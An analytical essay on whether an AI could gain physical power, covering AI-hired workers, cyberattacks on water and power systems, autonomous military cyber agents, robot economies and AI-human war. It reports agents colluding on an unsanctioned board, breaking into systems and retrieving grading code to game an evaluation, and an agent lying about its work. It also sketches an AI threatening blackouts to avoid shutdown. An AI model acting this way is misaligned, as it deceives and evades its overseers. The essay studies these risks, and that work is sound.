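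Andon Labs writes in *Towards a happy future with AI employers* that another of its agents, Bengt, hired a man to assemble a gym and paid him ten times the minimum wage. When staff rang the man afterwards, he had already guessed that his employer was an AI, because it "sounded like a bot" on the phone. He thought it was funny and had no complaints. An AI may not need to hide that it is an AI if the work is harmless and the pay is good.

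These agents had a lot of help. The shop workers' legal employer is Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. An escaped AI would have to find its own money and a person or company to sign the contracts.

The agents were also not very good managers. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona, the agent running the café, which ordered 120 eggs although there was no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. To avoid fresh tomatoes spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, adds that Luna made false statements about its work and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan for the San Francisco shop.

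Mona's staff caught the mistakes because they knew what a café is for. People working on a secret project would not know its purpose, so they would be worse at catching an AI's errors. This is a serious problem for the hidden laboratories and bases in some takeover stories. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but an AI directing strangers in a building it cannot see would still depend on what they chose to tell it.

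RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, was set up to let AI agents hire people for small jobs. It advertises more than 787,000 profiles and suggests tasks such as collecting a package or inspecting a shop. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined the 303 tasks listed on February 20. The median pay was $25. Channels meant for software accounted for 32.7 per cent of the listings, but they could not tell how many of those had a person behind them. One account that looked like an AI agent requested an urgent delivery.

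Workers were eager for the tasks, with a median of 29 applications per listing. It is less clear how much work anyone did, because 35 of the 37 listings marked as completed showed no worker hired. Many of the tasks did not require leaving home. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) studied a larger collection from May, nearly all of it from RentAHuman, and found that 48.5 per cent of 779 tasks involved physical action.

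So an AI with money could probably get many small errands done. The evidence that it could get Karnofsky's headquarters built is much weaker, because that would take years of skilled work by people who didn't talk about it or ask what it was for.

Karnofsky's premise about machines depends more on which machines people decide to connect to AI. An AI can steer a robot or a drone remotely only if the machine exists and accepts its commands. He expects companies and governments to give AIs this access because it will be profitable. In that case, the AI would not have to recruit anyone to get the equipment.

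### Would a superintelligence need help?

Karnofsky deliberately kept his AIs at human level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Eliezer Yudkowsky make the stronger claim that an AI far more intelligent than people would invent its own means of physical action. Bostrom's AI has "cognitive superpowers" in areas such as hacking, strategy and technological research. It prepares in secret, designs weapons that are cheap and quick to build, and acts only when people can no longer stop it. In one example, it covers the world with tiny robots that hunt for their targets. Because the AI would have designed these drones itself, it would hardly matter how many drones armies already owned.

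Yudkowsky has long used the example of an AI that builds molecular machines, as Sable does at the end of his story with Soares. In an earlier version, the AI gets laboratories to make custom molecules and a person to combine them. The AI still needs a human to do that one physical task, but the person does not understand it.

The objection is that this argument stacks one contested assumption on another. AI would have to become vastly more intelligent than people. The machines would have to be physically possible, and the AI would have to design them correctly after very few experiments, since experiments take time and people might notice them. Someone would also have to build the first ones with existing equipment. If each of these four assumptions had a 70 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be

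0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 24 per cent

The 70 per cent is invented, but the combined probability falls quickly with each added step, whatever the exact figures. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson complained in 2023 that the story leading from a training run to the death of all life had "a few too many gaps". *Memetic Judo #2* leaves out superintelligence for a similar reason: people who reject that assumption would reject everything that depends on it.

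Yudkowsky would answer that molecular machines are only an example, and that an AI unable to build them would find something else. This is a fair reply to doubts about any one technology, because having several possible routes makes it more likely that at least one would work. It does not address doubts about superintelligence, which all of these routes require.

### Ordinary weapons and good strategy

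The essay "Stuxnet, not Skynet" argues that only modest improvements in drones, robots, cyberweapons and biological weapons would be needed to kill people in huge numbers, and that the real danger is an AI strategist that can combine them. The title contrasts Skynet, the AI that makes war on humanity in the *Terminator* films, with Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment while showing the technicians false readings.

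In the essay's scenario, an AI company comes to rely on an AI adviser that it does not understand. The adviser keeps the company ahead while secretly putting copies of itself into its competitors' systems. It then encourages everyone to automate their factories and armed forces, perhaps by arranging a war. Within a few years, the economy can run without people. According to the essay, killing people is then easier than the automation was, and the AI can use military drones, a virus or both.

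The essay compares this to the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs. The Spanish won with ordinary attacks and sieges, helped by guns, steel and resistance to disease. The comparison also supports Karnofsky's point about allies, because most of the soldiers on the Spanish side were local people who hated Aztec rule.

This version answers only part of the objection, because it removes the molecular machines but keeps the superintelligence in the form of a "vastly superhuman" adviser. It also makes existing machines much more important. If the AI wins with ordinary drones and robots, people could make its task harder by building fewer of them or keeping them off networks it can reach. Those precautions might achieve very little against Bostrom's AI.

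### The break-in at Hugging Face

All these arguments assume that AIs will cooperate to do things their developers have forbidden. Some readers asked Karnofsky why they would, since even small differences between their goals might bring them into conflict. He replied that there was no clear answer, but that AIs with similar training might well have similar goals.

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The following month, the independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

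The agents also got into their own developer's systems. According to OpenAI, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, five of them ran commands on the company's research computers on July 19, building on other agents' work. They changed the settings of the evaluation and retrieved private code used to grade it.

This is strong evidence that AI agents can cooperate in large numbers without permission, and that isolating them can fail. It is weaker evidence about cooperation between rivals, because all the agents came from one company and were working on the same evaluation.

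As far as is publicly known, the attack gave the agents access to computers and information, but not to weapons, machinery or human helpers. METR concluded that their main motive was apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored. They could learn that over the network, so the incident does not show how far they would have got if they had needed human helpers or machinery.

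## Physical damage done through computer networks

The agents that broke into Hugging Face reached only computers and data. Other computers run machinery, and someone who breaks into those can cause physical damage without a robot or a weapon. In McLaughlin (2026), *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, a former city technology chief explains that small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers open the valves and dose the chemicals in a water plant. Power stations, food factories and chemical works use them too. Much of this equipment is decades old, and operators may have to shut down a plant to update it.

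In July 2026, attackers used a network to shut down the controls of a pump at the water treatment plant in Braham, a Minnesota town of about 1,700 people. Workers arrived on a Monday to find that the pump had stopped. The attackers could cause this physical disruption without bringing equipment of their own because the town's pump was already connected to a computer.

### Three attacks by states

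Stuxnet is the best-known case of software breaking machines. The United States and Israel reportedly made this worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, in late 2009 or early 2010, more than they expected from ordinary breakdowns. The plant had 8,692 centrifuges in November 2009, according to The Christian Science Monitor, so Stuxnet may have destroyed about 12 per cent of them.

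Iran soon made up the loss. *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (Albright and Walrond, 2011) reports that the plant's output had risen to about 150 kilograms of low-enriched uranium a month by October 2011, although this took disproportionately more centrifuges. Iran's stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) doubts that Stuxnet did much. She calls the evidence of its impact circumstantial and thinks the worm may even have benefited Iran on balance.

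The attacks on Ukraine's electricity grid affected more people but for less time. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut off about 225,000 customers. Engineers restored power within about six hours by operating switches by hand, but the electricity companies went without some of their automation for months. A second attack a year later cut off about a fifth of Kyiv for roughly an hour. Since the full-scale invasion of 2022, Russia has done far more damage to the grid with missiles and drones than by hacking, because the strikes destroy equipment that engineers have to replace.

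NotPetya, a worm that Russian military intelligence released against Ukraine in June 2017, spread within hours to companies around the world, including some in Russia, and made their computers unusable. The shipping company Maersk had to stop work at some of its ports and spent ten days reinstalling about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. The US government estimated the total damage at about $10 billion. NotPetya and WannaCry, another worm from the same year, together cost more than $14 billion. That is ten times the threshold Stix and colleagues set for loss of control, and about half the cost of the least costly scenario they studied.

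Among these cases, NotPetya is also the clearest example of a military losing control of a weapon, since the people who released it could not call it back. But it could not choose new goals or learn from failure, and companies recovered by rebuilding their systems.

### Cyber agents and armed robots

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) define a military cyber agent as a fully autonomous AI agent that plans and carries out cyber operations. They worry that such agents could spread like a computer worm, and they think these agents are a likelier route to catastrophic loss of control than armed robots. They use "catastrophe" for events well short of extinction, and the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people, is near the bottom of their scale.

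Dubber and Lazar compare a single rogue armed robot to an industrial accident, because it will run out of fuel and ammunition, or break down. Software needs no ammunition and can copy itself. Defenders can unplug an agent that runs in only one data centre, but if it has spread copies across many countries, they have to find every one. Dubber and Lazar also describe an agent that divides its model among many machines and keeps spare pieces, so that it could repair itself after losing some of them. They think removing it completely might mean rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications.

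Dubber and Lazar argue that states would build agents to attack water or electricity supplies because threatening essential services is a way to coerce an enemy. A state might also want a "cyber dead hand", which would retaliate automatically if an attack destroyed its government or cut it off from the network. This would appeal most to countries that cannot afford nuclear weapons. Fear of falling behind would push states to deploy such agents before testing them properly.

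The agent could therefore do enormous harm by continuing to follow its military purpose after its makers wanted it to stop, even if it never came to hate humanity or planned to take over.

There is good evidence that states target infrastructure. US intelligence agencies judged that Iran was probably behind the July 2026 attacks on Minnesota's water systems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). American officials have warned for years about Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China that has hidden inside US infrastructure, possibly to prepare for a war over Taiwan. People direct these operations, though, and Dubber and Lazar found no public evidence in 2025 that any state had deployed a fully autonomous cyber agent. They argued that AI tools could already carry out most of an attack but were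 weakest at deciding what to do once inside.

Dubber and Lazar also think that two groups of researchers have overlooked the danger. They write that AI safety researchers warn that a superintelligence could escape but are vague about how it would then cause damage, while military ethicists concentrate on armed robots and on who is responsible when one kills. Their criticism of safety researchers is less convincing now than it was in 2025. Recent takeover stories describe hacking at length, and some scenarios in the *Loss of Control Playbook* end with critical infrastructure out of action. Still, the AIs in the takeover stories hack mainly to steal, hide and deceive, and seldom to shut down services such as water.

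### Fragility, size and a ban

Dubber and Lazar consider three objections. The first is that AI agents are fragile, because they often fail in unfamiliar situations and an enemy would feed them false information. Dubber and Lazar reply that computers exchange data in standard, labelled formats, so a cyber agent has less to interpret than a robot looking through a camera. They add that WannaCry and NotPetya did billions of dollars of damage without adapting to anything.

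A worm can wipe office computers in much the same way everywhere, but physical damage is harder to repeat because pumps and turbines differ from plant to plant. Stuxnet's makers, for example, designed it for the equipment at Natanz. These differences offer some protection, but AI may be weakening it. Security experts quoted in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) say that AI has not fundamentally changed how hackers break in, but has reduced the time and expertise they need to understand specialised equipment.

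Defenders might also notice a large model copying itself, because it takes up a lot of storage. But Dubber and Lazar point out that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large organisations without being quickly detected. An agent could also put full copies only on machines with spare capacity.

But moving a model is easier than running it. The most capable models need many expensive chips, and the owners of those chips may notice that someone else is using them. Dubber and Lazar admit that spreading one model across distant machines would make it slower, but they think this is an engineering problem that states could solve within a few years. An agent might also manage with a smaller model. In 2026, University of Toronto researchers built a worm around an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) released in 2025. The Chinese technology site CBINEWS (2026) reports in *Autonomous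 AI attacks approach the "kinetic disaster" red line* that the worm found weaknesses in a test company network and adapted as it spread.

The last objection is that states could ban such agents, as they have limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar doubt this would work. Cyber weapons are cheap and easy to deny, and inspectors would struggle to check compliance, because revealing the software flaws a weapon exploits makes the weapon useless. Code also leaks, as when a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency and criminals soon had them. Dubber and Lazar also fear that a ban would leave defenders complacent.

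These reasons suggest that a ban would not be enough, but it could still help. Dubber and Lazar's argument depends on states building the most dangerous agents, and states are the actors most able to restrain themselves. Dubber and Lazar also rely on such restraint when they ask governments not to hand these agents to proxy groups. Little of this restraint is in writing at present. Even the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons leaves out cyber capabilities.

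### What AI added in 2026

Braham was one of more than 30 Minnesota water systems that attackers hit over two days in July. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*, writes that dozens of utilities in at least 12 states eventually reported intrusions. In the same month, suspected Iranian hackers took a small British power generator offline for four days. Zorz (2026), in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*, reports that the outage had no noticeable effect on the national supply.

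It is unclear whether AI played any part in the water attacks. On August 17, CBINEWS reported no evidence that it had. Two days later, the National Security Agency, the FBI and three other US agencies warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against a common type of industrial controller. Sabin writes that this type of controller had a key role in the water attacks. The agencies believed that the hackers were mostly exploring and testing, probably to prepare for later disruption. The possible effects they listed included accidents, damaged equipment and failures that spread from one site to another.

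In another campaign, AI agents did more of the work. According to CBINEWS, in early July attackers used a system of up to eight specialised agents, built on open-source software, to get into government systems, a nuclear safety regulator and at least seven energy companies. They stole data and login details. The system resembles the agent that Dubber and Lazar describe, although people still launched the campaign and the reported harm was theft.

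Tests suggest that models could help with physical disruption as well. The security company Frenos gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan attacks. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports the results of 2,520 attempts to produce a complete plan:

| Models | Attempts that produced a successful plan |
|---|---|
| The three best | About 90% |
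| Three others that Frenos considered frontier models | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| The best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| The best American open-weight model | 5.2% |

Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot tell whether they scored low because they lacked ability or because safeguards made them refuse. The models also only had to write plans. Carrying one out would mean dealing with unexpected equipment and with operators trying to stop the attack. However, the researchers used a simple set-up, and Frenos's technology chief thinks a better one would have raised the scores. Frenos benefits from alarm because it sells security testing to industrial companies, but other evidence also suggests that AI can help attackers. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes a report in which Anthropic's Claude helped to develop attack strategies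 against controllers that water utilities use.

The open-weight result may matter more for loss of control than the 90 per cent figure. A company can monitor a model that runs on its own servers and cut off users who misuse it, but it cannot do either once people have downloaded the model.

### Deaths and manual control

As far as anyone has been able to measure, cyberattacks have killed very few people. Stuxnet, the blackouts in Ukraine and the 2026 water attacks caused no known deaths. Attacks on hospitals are more dangerous because they delay treatment. Health economists at the University of Minnesota estimated that from 2016 to 2021, ransomware, which locks computers until the victim pays, killed between 42 and 67 hospital patients on Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people. The tsunami at the bottom of Dubber and Lazar's scale killed about 3,000 times as many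 people.

The toll has been low partly because people can often run the machinery themselves. In Braham, workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow within a couple of hours, while the town drew on its water tower. In Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, crews kept the system running throughout the attack, with no effect on water levels or quality (Stengle and Tucker, 2026, *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant*). Elsewhere, the attacks caused flooding and losses of pressure, and some places told residents to boil their water. Officials found no evidence that drinking water had become unsafe, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University. Water operators told McLaughlin that poisoning a supply remotely might be difficult, although one could imagine a hacker changing the pressure until a pipe burst.

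Manual control requires enough people who know the plant, and Cavendish, Vermont, has only two water and wastewater operators. If utilities automate more and employ fewer people, they will have fewer who can run the plant manually in an emergency. The water in a tower lasts only hours or days. Broken machines can't be run by hand. A large power transformer can take more than a year to replace, so an attack that destroyed many of them would be far worse than one that opened switches.

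An AI could also keep coming back. If a plant takes R days to repair and then works for W days until the next successful attack, the share of time it is out of action is

R ÷ (R + W)

The British generator took four days to recover. If an attack succeeded after every 30 days of operation, the generator would be out of action for 4 of every 34 days, or about 12 per cent of the time. If the attacker needed only four days to get back in, it would be out of action half the time. Dubber and Lazar's self-copying agent might continue indefinitely, whereas human hackers get tired, run out of money or change targets. This persistence is the best reason to think that the agent would be worse than its predecessors.

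The calculation assumes that operators keep reconnecting the same equipment. After a few attacks they would probably disconnect it and accept the extra work. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that he had kept remote technology out of his own system because securing it would cost too much. On a larger scale, Dubber and Lazar similarly recommend that operators divide networks into separate parts, keep manual overrides and hold paper or other non-digital backups. They acknowledge that this advice is old and that many operators have not followed it because of the cost.

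Natural disasters give some idea of what a larger attack could do. In February 2021, a winter storm cut off electricity to more than four million Texas homes and businesses, many of them for days, and state officials counted 246 deaths, mostly from cold. A blackout lasting months across a continent could kill far more people, because water, fuel, hospitals and food distribution all depend on electricity. An attack that caused such a blackout could reach Dubber and Lazar's threshold for catastrophe, but it would be very unlikely to cause extinction by itself, since more than 600 million people already live without electricity.

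### Cutting its own power

An AI that attacks through software doesn't need ammunition, as an armed robot does, but it still depends on power stations that other people run. Shutting down the grid would also threaten its own computers, because data centres need electricity and many need water for cooling. Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, told McLaughlin that Iran may have attacked American water systems partly to show that it could cut off data centres. Most large data centres have diesel generators, but those run out of fuel in days unless lorries deliver more.

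How much an AI's need for electricity protects people depends on the AI's goals. A misaligned AI that is trying to gain power over the long term has a strong reason to keep the grid running, at least until it has another source of electricity. A military AI ordered to disable a country's infrastructure might have no reason to preserve itself, and could cause a disaster that also shut down many of its own copies. Their files would stay on disk, and the copies might start running again when the electricity returned.

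An AI could also attack selectively, for example by blacking out one country while running in another, or by sparing the areas around the data centres it used. This would be harder than a general attack because power systems are interconnected and failures can spread in ways their operators do not foresee.

For an AI trying to avoid being shut down, access to the grid would be more useful for making threats than for causing lasting damage. The AI could cut off a city's electricity for an hour, restore it, and demand that nobody shut the AI down. The threat would be weaker if the city could run its pumps by hand and the government could find the data centre where the AI was running.

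## Whether an AI could keep power without human labour

An AI that did not attack the power grid would still need people to keep the grid running. The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee raised this objection in his newsletter, Understanding AI. He wrote that few if any robots could mend overhead power lines and underground cables, drive delivery lorries or replace failing servers. Data centres also need new chips, which come from factories that depend on thousands of specialists, so an AI that destroyed humanity would soon stop working for lack of power and hardware.

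How soon depends on what fails first. Power stations need fuel and repairs, and without electricity everything else stops within days. Chips last longer. If a tenth of an AI's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, the share still working after ten years would be

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 per cent

The failure rate is invented, but it shows that some of the AI's needs would be more urgent than others. It would almost immediately need robots that could run and repair power stations, but it might have years to learn how to make chips.

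Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died (*Self-sufficient AI*, 2026). It would need robots, power stations, mines and chip factories as well as software. She argues that AIs would have to reach this point before killing the last person, or they would die out too. This gives AIs a reason to wait only if they want to survive, and the military cyber agent that Dubber and Lazar describe might not.

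### How many people an AI would need

Cotra guesses, and Lee agrees, that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people, but they disagree about how fast that number could fall. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, they discuss a society in which an AI makes all the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions, much like the workers in Clymer's takeover story. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can completely replace people, although he hopes nobody would put up with it.

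Cotra thinks a few thousand people might be enough if millions of robots did the rest. Lee thinks that number is far too low because the remaining jobs are spread out. Even if robots did 99 per cent of the work in a Chilean mine, someone would have to be at that mine to do the last 1 per cent, and the same is true of forests, crawl spaces and telephone poles all over the world.

The number of people an AI needs matters because the AI could not easily coerce tens of millions of skilled workers without anyone organising against it. If it needed only a few hundred people, it could threaten them or find willing helpers. Cotra would like researchers to work out how many people the AI industry depends on today and track the number as it shrinks.

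Workers' knowledge could be as hard to replace as their labour. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that more capable AIs could work out the rest by trial and error. Trial and error would take time, but the AIs might have enough if their existing chips lasted for years and they already had a reliable source of power.

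### Using machines that are already connected

Some people in online forums reply that an AI could run much of the grid through devices already connected to networks. The attacks on Ukraine's grid showed that an intruder can operate some of these devices.

Remote commands can open a grid's switches, but keeping the grid running also takes physical work, such as rehanging fallen lines, delivering coal and replacing burnt-out transformers. With connected devices alone, an AI would have some time before something broke that needed repair by hand, perhaps a long time where the electricity came from dams, solar panels or nuclear reactors.

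A commenter on Lee's article gave two other examples. An AI that took over an Amazon warehouse could send products anywhere, and one that controlled Google Maps could redirect traffic. In both cases people would do the physical work without realising whose instructions they were following. These are good examples of how an AI might achieve its goals through people, but neither method would work if there were no people left.

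### Turchin's answer

The existential risk researcher Alexey Turchin accepts much of the maintenance objection, but thinks that its force depends on what the AI is trying to achieve. Turchin's *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates three outcomes:

| Outcome | Does the AI need a self-sustaining robot economy? |
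|---|---|
| The AI kills everyone and stops running itself | No |
| The AI rules over people and makes them work | No |
| The AI rules a world without people | Yes |

The maintenance objection therefore rules out only the last outcome, and only until the robots exist. The other two could still be existential catastrophes.

Yudkowsky would answer the objection by saying that a superintelligence could replace human workers with molecular machines. Many people doubt that either is possible, so Turchin imagines a world where neither is and asks whether AI could still replace humanity. His scenario has three steps.

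First, the AI takes power in one country with human help. It might advise a puppet who wins an election, run an electronic system of government or stage a military coup. Turchin doubts that any country would put an AI in charge of its nuclear weapons, because nuclear forces are very cautious, but an AI that had taken over a nuclear-armed country would have those weapons anyway. It could not easily take over every country at once, because a method that worked on a dictator might fail in a democracy.

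Next, the AI builds its robot economy there. Robots build more robots, including humanoid ones that can operate machinery designed for people. Turchin expects chip factories to be the hardest part and thinks the whole step might take around a year. In the last step, the AI attacks the rest of the world with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and drone swarms.

### Could a robot economy stay hidden?

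The second step is the weakest. Turchin says the AI would be most vulnerable to attack during construction and would have to hide its work, probably by building underground. He also says its economy would have to grow to a size comparable to the world's, and admits that hiding it could be difficult.

"Difficult" understates the problem. The world generates about 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, which would take 3,500 large nuclear reactors running nonstop, and it has fewer than 450 reactors. The AI's economy could be much smaller than Turchin suggests, since it would not have to feed, house or entertain eight billion people. But even 1 per cent of the world's electricity would take about 35 large reactors, and satellites could detect their waste heat.

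The schedule is also very tight. Manufacturers may ship about 60,000 humanoid robots in 2026, according to a forecast in TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. Lee describes a world with 100 million to a billion robots. Getting from 60,000 to 100 million takes nearly 11 doublings, so doing it in a year would mean doubling the number about every five weeks, and mines, chip factories and power stations would have to expand fast enough to support that growth.

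Lee has made a similar argument against Karnofsky's idea of a secret AI headquarters. In the comments on his article, Lee imagines an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers. In most rich countries, it would need a permit to build a large factory, local officials would want to meet the chief executive, and some of the people working there would report it. A deserted island would need ports and airports first, and the United States would probably notice the deliveries. Small workshops around the world could make small arms but not the heavy equipment needed for a global war.

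Turchin's AI avoids some of these problems because it controls a government, which can issue permits and keep out journalists. States have hidden large projects before, but Iran failed to keep even a single site, its enrichment plant at Natanz, secret. A hidden economy would have to import ore, machine tools and chips in quantities that foreign suppliers and intelligence agencies would almost certainly notice.

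An AI that planned to use a country's robot factories later would only have to hide its intentions, because the country could build the factories openly, for profit. China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59 per cent of the world total, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), and nobody treated this as an act of war. A country that built such factories would look much like its competitors.

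### When people build the robots willingly

Humans might lose power without any AI intending to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen slowly, as companies and governments choose to replace people with machines that work better.

The argument starts from the fact that economies and states now serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. In the United States, workers have received around 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. Companies have to make what people want because people have the money, which they have mainly because companies need their work.

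Governments similarly depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future automated state to today's oil-rich "rentier" states, which can be less attentive to their citizens because they get little of their revenue from taxing them. An automated police force would reduce the state's dependence on people further, since it would not refuse to fire on a crowd, and could make revolution almost impossible.

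No single company or country could easily refuse to replace people with AI. A company that insisted on human managers would lose business to faster competitors, and a country that insisted on human soldiers might fear losing a war. Kulveit and colleagues also think that fixing one part of the problem could make another part worse. For example, if the state taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people would depend on a government that no longer needed their work or taxes.

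In the milder version, people stay rich but have less and less say in what the economy is for. In the worse version, AI businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until some people cannot afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could even end in human extinction, even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asked.

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests a way to measure how much an industry depends on human labour, although her own purpose was to forecast AI progress. She asks how much its output would fall if everyone in it stopped working. Farm output would still fall by 100 per cent, because tractors and harvesters would sit idle. An industry reaches what she calls "adequacy" when machines can first produce something without people, however badly, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. A general strike can stop an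 industry completely only until it reaches adequacy, and would benefit the owners once it reaches supremacy.

People might still keep their influence by owning the machines, or by voting for laws to protect themselves before their labour loses its value. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that property and voting rights are only as strong as the states that enforce them. That is a reason for concern, but it does not show that such rights would collapse. Many countries legally protect pensioners and children who do not work, although workers may support this because they have relatives who benefit or expect to grow old themselves.

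The argument also requires nearly complete automation. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that such accounts combine gradual disempowerment with uninterrupted progress in AI. If automation stalled at 95 or 99 per cent of each job, as Lee expects it to for a long time, the people who did the rest would be hard to replace and could bargain for a great deal. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, this happens only for a while. Wages rise at first, then collapse before the last tasks are automated.

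Under gradual disempowerment, Turchin's second step would not need secrecy. Investors would pay for the robots and governments would welcome them, as they do with the robot factories in *AI 2027*, so a misaligned AI aiming to rule without people might only have to wait for the robots to be built.

### Why mutual dependence may not keep the peace

Until robots can do all the work, AIs and people would need each other, which would give both a reason not to fight. The philosopher Simon Goldstein doubts that the peace would last. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model of war, a standard theory in international relations, to AIs that have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours.

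In this model, AIs and humanity want to divide resources worth 1. War destroys a share *d* and the winner takes the rest. If the AIs win with probability *p*, they can expect *p*(1 − *d*) from war and humanity can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These add up to 1 − *d*, so a peaceful deal leaves an extra *d* to share. For example, if each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys 20 per cent of the resources, each can expect 0.4 from fighting. Both sides do better with any deal that gives each of them more than 0.4.

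Wars still happen, and one reason is that the sides disagree about who would win. Goldstein thinks this is especially likely between AIs and people. They have never fought before, test scores say little about an AI's chances in a war, and many people may assume that an AI could never be more than an obedient tool. If the AIs' estimate of their own chances exceeds humanity's estimate of them by more than

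*d* ÷ (1 − *d*)

no deal will satisfy both sides. When war destroys 20 per cent, a gap of 25 percentage points is enough.

Mutual dependence helps prevent war, because war destroys much more if the AIs need human technicians and people need AI-run hospitals and farms. Once *d* reaches one half, the gap would have to exceed 100 percentage points, which is impossible. Two rational sides that understood how much they stood to lose would then always have some deal that both preferred to war.

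They might still not trust each other to keep it. Goldstein expects AIs to grow more powerful, perhaps suddenly, so any bargain they accepted today might not suit them tomorrow. Suppose that there are resources worth 1 to divide this year and another 1 next year, and that a war now would settle both. People have a 70 per cent chance of winning now but would have only 10 per cent next year, and war destroys 20 per cent. Attacking now is worth

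0.7 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.12

to people. If they wait, the AIs could give them everything this year and then offer as little as 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 next year. That makes 1.08 in total, so people would do better to attack. The AIs could work this out too and might strike first. Goldstein compares this to Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, which was meant to stop Iraq from becoming more powerful later.

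The numbers are invented, but they also illustrate how dependence can discourage an attack. If war destroyed half of everything, attacking now would be worth only 0.7, and people would prefer to wait. But robots that replaced human labour would reduce the AIs' losses from a war and improve their chances of winning it. The most dangerous period might therefore come when AIs no longer needed many people but people could still shut them down.

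An off switch is hard to bargain over for the same reason. If the AIs accepted one, they would lose power and have to trust people not to use the switch.

Goldstein also fears that a war with AIs would be hard to limit. Human enemies often stop at a border or a coastline, or agree to spare civilians, because both sides recognise these limits and have something similar to protect. AIs may have no cities, territory or civilians to protect. He suggests giving them some territory or political rights, as well as measuring their abilities better and capping improvements.

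Goldstein's model treats the AIs as a single side, or at least as an organised one. He describes how they might organise, for example by pooling money and going on strike, but AIs with different owners could just as well side with people. The model also fails if AIs become vastly more powerful than humanity. Goldstein compares such AIs to people who step on anthills and have no reason to bargain with the ants.

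### Robots in late 2026

About 5 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, 9 per cent more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. But according to the German research institute MERICS, most of those in China are fixed machines that do one job, such as assembly or sorting. These robots could not travel to a broken power line or another machine to repair it.

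Humanoid robots are more relevant to the maintenance objection because they could use tools and buildings designed for people. Estimates of shipments in the first half of 2026 range from 19,100, reported by TechRepublic, to more than 40,000 for China alone, a Chinese industry body's figure quoted in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026). Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot*), and the research company IDC nearly 25,000 (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*). The Chinese figure is far above the roughly 13,000 shipped worldwide in all of 2025, and the other three counts are several times higher than a year earlier.

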